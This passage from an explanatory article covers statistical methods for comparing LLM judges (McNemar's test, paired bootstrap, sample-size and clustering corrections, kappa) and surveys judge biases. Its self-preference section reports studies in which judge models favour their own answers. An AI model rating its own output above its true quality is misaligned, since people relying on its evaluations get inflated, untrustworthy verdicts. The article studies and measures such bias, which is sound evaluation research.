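> χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

A value above 3.84 corresponds to a p-value below 0.05. Soumik applied this version to 400 comparisons from MT-Bench. In the table below, the two "judges" are the same model with a plain prompt and with a prompt that combines both orders, reasoning and a list of criteria.

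| Model | Right only with the plain prompt | Right only with the combined prompt | χ² | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23 | 69 | 22.01 | below 0.0001 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 17 | 47 | 13.14 | 0.0003 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 27 | 45 | 4.01 | 0.045 |
| GPT-4o | 39 | 42 | 0.05 | 0.82 |

The new prompt corrected 42 of GPT-4o's verdicts and made 39 correct ones wrong, so the model's raw agreement hardly changed. Llama's result is less secure than its p-value suggests, because Soumik compared 20 combinations of model and prompt. Even if none of the prompts made any difference, we would expect about one of the 20 p-values to fall below 0.05. After a correction for this, the Claude and Gemini results in the table remain significant, but Llama's does not.

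With this test, a lead must also be at least six items to be significant. If one judge is right on five items that the other gets wrong, and the reverse never happens, the p-value is 2 / 2⁵ = 0.063. With six items it is 0.031. On a small benchmark such as FairEval, six items are 7.5 percentage points. The net gains from the debate between two copies of a model, described earlier, were five items at most, so neither gain could have been significant.

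### The paired bootstrap

McNemar's test compares raw agreement. When ties are allowed, two judges can have the same raw agreement and different kappas, so a comparison of kappas needs another method. The paired bootstrap imitates the drawing of new samples by reusing the items in the benchmark:

1. Draw 100 items at random from the 100, putting each one back after drawing it. Some items appear twice or more and others not at all.
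2. Keep each item's human label and both judges' verdicts together, so that the judges always face the same items.
3. Calculate both kappas on the new sample, including chance agreement, and subtract one from the other.
4. Repeat this several thousand times and sort the differences.
5. Cut off the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5%. The rest form the 95% interval, and the difference is significant if the interval excludes zero.

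In the example, one draw might contain 15 items on which only X is right and two on which only Y is, for a lead of 13 points in raw agreement. Another might contain eight items on which only X is right and four on which only Y is, for a lead of four points. Over many draws, the interval for raw agreement runs from about 2 to 16 points, as it did with the formula. Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for simple averages, but kappa is more complicated, and the bootstrap does not require treating chance agreement as fixed.

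### Calculating the sample size

Researchers can turn the paired standard error around to find how many items they need:

> n = 7.85 × (d − δ²) / δ²

The constant is (1.96 + 0.84)². The first number sets the significance threshold at 0.05, and the second gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size δ. Kotawala works through a case in which one model is right on 65% of items and the other on 60%, with a correlation of 0.30 between their results. Exactly one of them is then right on about 33% of items:

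> n = 7.85 × (0.33 − 0.05²) / 0.05² = 1,028

Kotawala warns that it is easy to get half this number by mistake. Several common calculators give a figure for separate samples, and the obvious adjustment for the correlation gives 515.

If the judges are more alike, so that exactly one is right on only 15% of items, 463 items are enough. The next table gives the smallest difference in raw agreement that each of four benchmarks can detect with 80% probability.

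| Benchmark | Items | Only one judge right on 15% of items | Only one judge right on 33% of items |
|---|---|---|---|
| FairEval | 80 | 11.6 points | 17.2 points |
| LLMBar | 419 | 5.3 points | 7.8 points |
| PandaLM | 999 | 3.4 points | 5.1 points |
| LLMEval2 | 2,553 | 2.1 points | 3.2 points |

Confirming FairEval's 1.6-point advantage for swapping would take about 3,100 items, even if exactly one of the two procedures was right on only 10% of them. Zhang and colleagues' lead of 77 items on LLMEval2 is probably real. It would be significant unless exactly one of the two methods was right on more than about 60% of items, which is unlikely because both use ChatGPT.

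A benchmark can produce a statistically significant result and still be too small to detect a difference of that size reliably. In one of Kotawala's comparisons, one model led another by 0.46 points on 10,042 questions, with a p-value of 0.049. Detecting a true difference of 0.46 points with 80% probability would take about twice as many questions.

### Thousands of votes on 80 questions

MT-Bench has 3,355 labelled comparisons, according to Soumik, but they cover only 80 questions, or about 42 comparisons per question. If a judge cannot solve a maths question, it may misjudge many of the pairs of answers to that question. Those mistakes are not independent, so the 3,355 comparisons contain less information than they would if each used a different question.

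The loss depends on how similar the results are within a question. Let m be the number of items per question, and r their correlation, which is 0 if items on the same question are no more alike than any others and 1 if they all give the same result:

> effective number of items = n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

With r = 0.05, MT-Bench's comparisons are worth about 1,100 independent items. With r = 1, they are worth 80.

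Even a small correlation matters when the groups are large. Miller found that allowing for the many questions that share a passage raised the standard error on a reading test from 0.44 to 1.34 points. Grouping can affect paired comparisons too. Kotawala calculated that 432 questions would be enough to separate two neighbouring models on a general knowledge test if the questions were independent. Allowing for groups of questions on the same subject raised the number to 13,621, because the gap between the models came mostly from particular subjects.

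The remedy is to resample whole questions. For MT-Bench, each bootstrap sample should contain 80 questions drawn with replacement, along with all their comparisons. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples in the same way, keeping all the paraphrased versions of a question together. Soumik's tests treat the 400 comparisons as independent, although there are about five per question. A correlation of 0.05 within questions would raise the p-value for Llama from 0.045 to about 0.07.

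### Published intervals for kappa

In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) report bootstrap intervals for agreement between judges and people. Five experts labelled a sample of the judges' decisions, and their majority label served as the reference. In one task, GPT-4.1 decided whether a formula a model had written from memory matched a published one. In another, GPT-5.4-mini checked whether proposed scientific laws met requirements such as never giving a negative value.

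| Task | Labels | Raw agreement | Kappa with bootstrap interval | Interval from the short formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching formulas | 135 | 89% | 0.77 ± 0.11 | ± 0.11 |
| Checking requirements | 892 | 92% | 0.82 ± 0.05 | ± 0.04 |

The short formula reproduces the interval for the first task. It gives a slightly narrower interval than the published one for the second task, where the 892 checks come from only 135 proposed laws and Huang and colleagues resampled whole proposals. On the first task, the average kappa between two experts was 0.76, well inside the judge's interval of 0.66 to 0.88. We therefore cannot tell from these data whether the judge agreed with the majority more or less closely than the experts agreed with each other.

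A bootstrap interval can be lopsided when kappa is close to 1. *EditPropBench* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.90 between two people on 52 items, with an interval from 0.74 to 1.00. Kappa cannot exceed 1, so an interval that extended as far above 0.90 as below it would have included impossible values.

### More items or more votes per item?

All these intervals treat the human labels as fixed, but other annotators would have produced some different labels. When each item has several votes, a bootstrap can resample the votes as well as the items. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) found that accounting for differences between raters in this way gives higher p-values, so researchers need more data to reach significance. With only one vote per item, resampling cannot show how much the labels would vary between annotators.

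Wrong labels also make judges look more alike, because the better judge loses credit for some of its correct verdicts. Take the earlier example of independent annotators who are each right 80% of the time, with no ties. Suppose one judge is truly ten points better than the other, and the two pick different responses on 30% of items. If q is the share of labels that are right, the measured difference is 2q − 1 times the true one. The sample-size formula then gives:

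| Votes per item | Labels that are right | Measured difference | Items needed | Votes needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 6.0 points | 646 | 646 |
| 3 | 89.6% | 7.9 points | 368 | 1,104 |
| 5 | 94.2% | 8.8 points | 293 | 1,465 |

If votes are the main cost, collecting one vote on each of many items is best. If items are scarce or expensive, as with long legal documents, collecting several votes per item makes better use of them.

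Published results differ on whether a fixed number of ratings should cover more items or include more ratings per item. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that rating each document once gave more stable rankings than rating half as many documents twice. In *Beyond Top Activations* (2025), a study of explanations for what individual neurons in a network detect, one or two raters per input gave the lowest error for most budgets. But *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that, for a fixed number of responses, collecting as many as 100 per item can make comparisons between two models more reproducible.

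The disagreement may come partly from what the researchers measured. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* also recommends more responses per item, together with metrics sensitive to how the responses are distributed. A majority label is the same whether people split six to four or ten to none. A metric that distinguishes these splits needs enough votes on each item to estimate them.

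One vote per item also provides no human baseline. A sensible compromise is to collect one vote on most items and at least three on a random subset. The subset supplies the baseline, and the remaining items narrow the interval around the judge's score.

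## How do recent judges score, and does a high kappa show that a judge is fair?

The best judges of early 2026 reach a kappa of about 0.9 where one response is verifiably better, and about 0.5 on MT-Bench, where people often disagree. If a judge has a high kappa, the order of the responses can't often decide its verdicts. The judge may still prefer long, heavily formatted or familiar text, especially if the human annotators share that preference.

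### Twenty-one judges on three benchmarks

In March and April 2026, Norman and colleagues collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 models. The models compared 2,391 pairs from MT-Bench, 350 from JudgeBench and 2,981 from RewardBench, all with the same prompt. To keep conditions similar, the researchers switched reasoning off or cut it short for most models that can reason before answering, so the scores may understate these models' abilities, particularly on maths and code.

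Kappa ranged from 0.376 to 0.511 on MT-Bench, from 0.271 to 0.875 on *JudgeBench* and from 0.616 to 0.898 on RewardBench. The table shows ten of the judges, with each judge's rank among all 21 in brackets.

| Judge | MT-Bench | JudgeBench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.511 (1) | 0.841 (2) | 0.898 (1) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.489 (2) | 0.875 (1) | 0.879 (4) |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.486 (3) | 0.545 (13) | 0.826 (12) |
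| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.465 (5) | 0.283 (20) | 0.769 (17) |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.457 (7) | 0.606 (9) | 0.879 (5) |
| GPT-4o | 0.451 (8) | 0.309 (18) | 0.745 (18) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.440 (13) | 0.633 (8) | 0.886 (2) |
| Minimax M2.7 | 0.430 (17) | 0.715 (5) | 0.834 (10) |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.406 (18) | 0.289 (19) | 0.616 (21) |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.376 (21) | 0.372 (16) | 0.798 (15) |

Eleven of the 21 judges moved at least four places between benchmarks, and Llama 3.3 70B fell 15 places from MT-Bench to *JudgeBench*. Some of this movement is noise. On MT-Bench, the 13 judges ranked fifth to 17th have kappas between 0.430 and 0.465, each with a 95% interval of about ±0.03. But noise can't explain Llama's fall. Even with an interval of about ±0.10, its kappa on *JudgeBench* is well below that of DeepSeek V3.2, which ranked close to Llama on MT-Bench.

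The judges' ranks on *JudgeBench* and RewardBench have a correlation of 0.89, but their ranks on MT-Bench have a correlation of only about 0.5 with those on either of the others. MT-Bench uses human preferences, while the other two rely mostly on differences that researchers could verify. Predicting which response people will like and recognising the correct one therefore seem to be partly separate skills.

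MT-Bench also distinguishes poorly between strong judges. OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 scored 0.309, 0.487 and 0.606 on *JudgeBench*, but 0.451, 0.451 and 0.457 on MT-Bench. The human labels probably limit the MT-Bench scores, since the three experts in the study by Calderon and colleagues had a Fleiss' kappa of only 0.49 on MT-Bench comparisons.

### How much of the gap comes from chance?

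On MT-Bench, Norman and colleagues found that raw agreement was 34 to 41 percentage points higher than kappa for every judge. About half of that gap arises because their raw figure leaves out the items that people called ties, while their kappa appears to include them. Their conclusion that raw agreement overstates a judge's ability to tell responses apart by the full gap is therefore too strong.

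Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, has a raw agreement of 0.849 and a kappa of 0.511. With two balanced labels and no ties, the same raw agreement would give:

> κ = 2 × 0.849 − 1 = 0.698

The correction for chance therefore explains about 15 of the 34 points, and the treatment of ties probably explains the other 19.

Soumik tested five of the same judges on 400 MT-Bench comparisons and counted ties in both measures, which allows an independent check.

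| Judge | Raw agreement, Norman and colleagues | Kappa, Norman and colleagues | Raw agreement, Soumik | Kappa, Soumik |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.829 | 0.447 | 0.660 | 0.455 |
| GPT-4o | 0.832 | 0.451 | 0.650 | 0.440 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.841 | 0.465 | 0.650 | 0.440 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.825 | 0.437 | 0.635 | 0.416 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.843 | 0.440 | 0.580 | 0.358 |

For the first four judges, the kappas nearly match, although the raw figures differ by 17 to 19 points. We would expect this if both kappas include ties but only Soumik's raw figures do. Claude Sonnet 4 is an exception because it declared a tie on 24% of items with Soumik's plain prompt. With step-by-step reasoning, it declared far fewer ties and its kappa rose to 0.445. When raw figures and kappas both include ties, they differ by 20 to 22 points for all five judges.

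Chance agreement is lower when labels are balanced than when they are skewed. Norman and colleagues say the opposite when they attribute the large gap on MT-Bench to its balanced labels. They also put chance agreement on MT-Bench at about one third, but raw agreement between 0.80 and 0.85 would then give a kappa between 0.70 and 0.78, not the 0.48 they state.

The gap is smaller on the other two benchmarks because the labels there include no ties and, on RewardBench, because the judges make fewer mistakes. With two balanced labels, the gap equals the error rate:

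> p_o − κ = p_o − (2p_o − 1) = 1 − p_o

On average, the judges were wrong on 21% of JudgeBench items and 9% of RewardBench items, with average gaps of about 24 and 10 points, respectively. Reporting kappa is still good advice, but subtracting 40 points from an MT-Bench percentage to correct for chance removes about twice as much as it should.

### Newer judges and other tasks

GPT-5.6 Sol, a model released after that study, did well at grading single factual answers. In *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026), it sorted answers from four models into three categories, and its kappa with human annotators was between 0.815 and 0.877. For every model, it rated slightly more answers as complete than the annotators did, by 2.0 percentage points for its own answers and 0.9 to 1.5 for the others. The gap between its own answers and the others is too small to establish self-preference. Agreement is easier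 when checking facts than when choosing the better of two blog posts, so these kappas are not comparable with those on MT-Bench.

Judges scored much lower in *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (2026), which tested 144 combinations of model and prompt on pairs of replies to hateful posts. The best kappa was 0.245 for judging which reply was more coherent and 0.035 for judging which was more suitable. The best performers were fairly old open models such as Qwen 2.5 72B, so newer judges may do better.

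Some recent benchmarks also show that a judge can match most human labels and still do little better than a constant answer. For *PRIMEAPE*, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) collected human preferences on 2,205 pairs in seven languages, with separate labels for relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of 12 judges, matched 68.8% of the labels. Always giving the most common label would match 66.0%, and none of the other 11 judges beat that. The constant answer scores so high mainly because many labels are ties, including 94.6% of those for safety. Gemini's lead over it is much clearer on macro-F1, which gives each label equal weight. Gemini scores 49.4 and the constant answer scores 28.3.

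In *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026), a judge agreed with the researchers on 102 of 105 responses, but its kappa was 0 because it called every response a faithful description, including the three that were inaccurate.

Results in medicine vary almost as widely. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies and compared kappas from ten of them, which ranged from 0.59 to 0.88 with a median of 0.78. The study with the lowest kappa had a raw agreement of 0.80, and its kappa was lower because one rating was much more common than the others. In another study, Claude Opus 4.6 had a kappa of 0.78 when it checked the original medical concepts, but 0.24 when it checked ones the researchers had altered. A third judge matched at least one expert on 83% of items but the majority of experts on only 51%. The median may be too high, because researchers are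 less likely to publish a study built on a judge that failed its validation.

Claims that judges now agree with people better than people agree with each other also need care. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) reported this for judges including Gemini 3.1 Pro, but warns that the result compares judges with a majority vote but people with each other. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) corrected for this mismatch and found that people still led overall on all three benchmarks it examined.

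### Three judges with the same kappa

Suppose a benchmark has two equally common labels and no ties. On a share f of the items, a judge picks the first slot whatever the responses contain, and it is right on all the others. Picking the first slot is also right half the time, by luck:

> p_o = (1 − f) + f / 2 = 1 − f / 2
>
> κ = 2p_o − 1 = 1 − f

If f is 0.2, kappa is 0.80. Two other judges with different faults can have the same kappa. One gets a random 10% of its verdicts wrong. The other picks the longer response on 20% of items, where that response is better only half the time, and is right on the rest.

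| Judge | Kappa | Conflict rate | First slot chosen | Same verdict when repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the first slot on 20% of items | 0.80 | 20% | 60% | 100% |
| Makes random mistakes on 10% of verdicts | 0.80 | 18% | 50% | 82% |
| Picks the longer response on 20% of items | 0.80 | 0% | 50% | 100% |

The judge that makes random mistakes is unreliable but does not favour any kind of response. Its conflict rate (the share of verdicts that change when the responses swap slots) is nearly the same as that of the judge with position bias, but the two differ in how often they pick the first slot. The judge that prefers longer responses looks perfect on both slot measures and on repetition.

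Kappa limits how often the order of the answers can change a judge's verdict. A verdict that changes with the order is wrong in one of the two orders. On balanced items without ties, the share of items where this happens (the conflict rate) can therefore be at most 1 − κ. Claude Opus 4.6 has a kappa of 0.875 on *JudgeBench*, which allows a conflict rate of at most about 12.5%, and its actual rate is 2.2%. A kappa of 0.5 is a weak limit because it allows a conflict rate of up to 50%.

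Norman and colleagues' results show the same limits. Across the 17 judges with published conflict rates, those with higher kappas tended to have fewer conflicts, with a rank correlation of 0.83 on MT-Bench and 0.89 on JudgeBench. But across all 21 judges, kappa on MT-Bench was almost unrelated to position bias, which is how strongly a judge favours one slot (rank correlation 0.16). DeepSeek V3.2 had the third-highest kappa and the third-largest position bias, while GPT-5.4-mini had the lowest kappa and one of the smallest biases. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash had similar kappas (0.447 and 0.437) but very different position biases (0.002 and 0.125).

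### Repeatable verdicts can still be biased

Qwen 3 8B gave the most repeatable verdicts in the study. Its test-retest reliability, or agreement with itself on the same items, was 0.992 out of 1 on MT-Bench. It also had the largest position bias of the 21 judges, 0.192. Gemini 2.5 Flash also had both high reliability (0.988) and a large position bias (0.125).

When the order of the two responses was reversed, Qwen's verdict changed on 18.9% of MT-Bench items and 36.7% of JudgeBench items. It hardly ever changed when the order stayed the same, so nearly all of these changes must be due to the order. High test-retest reliability does not rule out this kind of bias, since a judge that always picked the first response would be perfectly reliable by that measure.

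The exact size of Qwen's bias is less certain. Norman and colleagues define position bias as the distance between the first slot's win rate and one half. Without ties, that distance can be at most half the conflict rate, so Qwen's could be at most 0.095. The published figure of 0.192 would make sense if it were the difference between the two slots' win rates, or if ties counted as losses for the first slot.

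Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, separate bias from inconsistency directly. They send each original prompt twice, send a changed version once, and calculate:

> excess = share of verdicts changed by the cue − share changed by repetition

A cue is an irrelevant change, such as swapping the responses or adding a fake citation. The study classifies a judge as biased only if the 95% interval for the excess lies entirely above 0.05.

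By this standard, none of the five 2026 language models they tested had position bias. The five were Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash, GPT-6.1 Sol and the open model Qwen3.8-27B. Lukassen and colleagues also tested eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed answer instead of writing text. These were more consistent than the 2026 language models and 37 times cheaper, but all eight changed verdicts when the responses swapped places. They were even more sensitive to tone. Rewriting the better response in an emotional tone lowered a typical model's accuracy from 99% to 42%.

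Some judges still show position bias, though. In *Structural Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Piaget, Rosselet and Gaspoz, 2026), four language models made 8,000 blind comparisons of dictionary definitions and chose the first definition 65.7% of the time. Two definitions of the same word are often about equally good, so their order has more influence. Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025), in another paper called *Judging the Judges*, studied 15 judges and found that position bias depends strongly on the difference in quality between the two responses.

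### Length and formatting

Studies of length bias disagree, partly because they measure different things. Norman and colleagues found that the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011 for every judge, so they consider length bias small under their prompt. Soumik had a model expand 50 responses without adding new facts, then measured how much more often each judge chose the longer version than the shorter one. On a scale where +1 means always choosing the longer version, Llama 3.3 70B scored +0.44, Gemini 2.5 Pro +0.40 and Gemini 2.5 Flash +0.24. GPT-4o was close to neutral at −0.04, and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred the shorter version at −0.12.

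Llama's correlation in the first study was 0.001, so the two methods lead to opposite conclusions about the same model. The expanded pairs are better evidence because the two responses in each pair have nearly the same content. In ordinary pairs, a longer response is often more complete, so even a fair judge's verdicts should correlate with length. A correlation near zero for all 21 judges is therefore surprising and may result from how it was calculated. For example, if the researchers swapped the responses but not the recorded lengths, the correlations in the two orders would cancel out.

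Comparing judges with people avoids treating every preference for length as a bias. Mikhailov and colleagues found that 10 of their 12 judges chose the longer response more often than the annotators did. *DSArena* (2026), which compares reports written by data-science agents, makes the same comparison for several features. It also looks separately at pairs in which one report has better figures and the other is more accurate.

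Newer judges may penalise length instead of rewarding it. In the tests by Lukassen and colleagues, all five 2026 models changed some verdicts when the better response was padded. This may be fair, because the worse response in each of those pairs was just as correct and complete, only less clear, so padding the better one could remove its advantage.

Formatting had a larger effect than position in Soumik's study. Each pair had the same content in plain prose and in markdown, a simple markup language for headings, lists and bold text. On the same scale as for length, the preference for markdown was 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4, 0.40 for Llama and 0.10 for GPT-4o. Position bias was at most 0.04. Soumik averaged the results over both orders, so position bias can't explain the preference for markdown.

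Two people, one of them Soumik, compared 30 of the pairs to test whether markdown is simply easier to read. They chose markdown 57% of the time, while four of the five judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time. Because there were only 60 human verdicts, the interval around 57% is wide, from about 44% to 70%. The judge at 97% is clearly above that range, but the one at 73% is only just above it. Claude Sonnet 4 always chose markdown for maths and factual questions but was neutral on creative writing, so it may partly have rewarded a layout that suits technical answers.

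The evidence that style bias exceeds position bias is also weaker than the evidence that style bias exists, because Soumik tested position bias on identical responses, which are an easy case. A fairer comparison would measure both biases on the same pairs of close but not identical responses.

### Self-preference

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) separates self-preference from real differences in quality by comparing each judge's ranking of its own medical answers with the other judges' rankings of them. Every judge favoured its own answers, including some judges whose answers were among the weakest. On average, a judge ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the others did.

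The result for an individual judge depends on the measure.

| Judge | Own answer wins | Places gained in the ranking | Bias in scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.4% | 0.97 | 0.02 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 73.7% | 1.24 | 0.67 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56.8% | 0.68 | 0.55 |

Claude Opus 5 looks the most biased of the three by win rate and the least biased by scores. Its answers had the best average rank in the study, 1.89, so a win rate close to 100% is weak evidence of self-preference. That rank also limits how many places it could gain.

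Other studies support this. Mikhailov and colleagues took 12 pairings of a judge and a related model and compared the judge's choices with those of people and unrelated judges. In nine, the judge favoured the related model, particularly on naturalness and overall quality. Piaget and colleagues report a self-preference of up to 73.3 percentage points on dictionary definitions. The medical result is stronger evidence than a raw preference like this, because it compares opinions about the same answer. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) describes another safeguard, which is to use tasks with verifiable answers, because quality can't explain why a judge prefers its own wrong answer to a correct one.

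Li and colleagues point to a related danger when a judge evaluates a model from the same family. The two may lack the same knowledge, so even with the model's name hidden, the judge may miss an error because it would have made the same one.

### When annotators share the bias

A bias lowers a judge's kappa only if it makes the judge disagree more with the human labels. If the annotators have the same bias, it can raise kappa.

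Suppose 100 pairs have balanced slots and no ties, and one response in each pair is truly better. The annotators choose the worse response on ten pairs because it is longer, and they choose the better response on the other 90.

| Judge | Correct verdicts | Matches with human labels | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks the better response | 100 | 90 | 0.80 |
| Makes the same ten mistakes as the annotators | 90 | 100 | 1.00 |

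The biased judge gets a perfect score, higher than that of the judge that is never wrong. In general, if the annotators choose the worse response on a fraction h of the items, a perfect judge's kappa is 1 − 2h. Training a judge to imitate such labels would raise its kappa and teach it the annotators' bias.

Higher agreement among annotators would not reveal the problem, because they agree with each other on these ten items too. The concern is realistic, since the lawyers' preferences in JudgmentBench shifted when researchers reversed which response was longer. Labels based on an answer key are safer because no annotator's taste affects them. Preference labels need a separate test for the bias, such as padding one response and checking whether people and judges change their choices.

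Adding more judges does not remove a shared bias either. Mikhailov and colleagues found that a majority vote among judges did no better than the best single judge. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark of advertising in chatbot responses, a vote among eight untrained judges matched human labels less well than one small model trained on human preferences. The trained model may have done better because it recognised quality, because it had learned the annotators' tastes, or both, and we can't tell which from its agreement with people.

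### A judge trained to ignore irrelevant cues

For FairJudge, Yang and colleagues tried to train the biases out of a model with eight billion parameters. The training has three stages:

1. The model learns to judge from examples that include written criteria, reasoning and a verdict.
2. It sees two judgments of the same pair, one that ignores changes in order, length or format and one that the changes have influenced. Training makes judgments of the first kind more likely.
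3. It earns a reward when the scores it gives two responses separately lead to the same verdict as a direct comparison.

On PandaLM's human-labelled items, raw agreement rose from 69.6% for the original model to 76.8% for FairJudge. Yang and colleagues do not report kappa. If both models used win, tie and lose about as often as the annotators did, kappa rose from roughly 0.48 to 0.61.

Agreement clearly improved, but this does not show how much bias the training removed. Leaving out the second stage, which targets bias, lowered agreement by only 1.1 percentage points, or about 11 of the 999 items. The small difference could mean that little bias remained to remove, that the stage had little effect, or that the annotators shared some of the biases. The paper does not compare conflict rates before and after training, which would have directly tested the effect on position bias. The preferred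 judgments in the second stage also came from a stronger model, so FairJudge may have learned that model's biases.

The paper reports that FairJudge's separate scores and direct comparisons led to the same verdict on 65.5% of pairs, compared with 60.6% for the original model. FairJudge's two methods still disagreed on about a third of the pairs.
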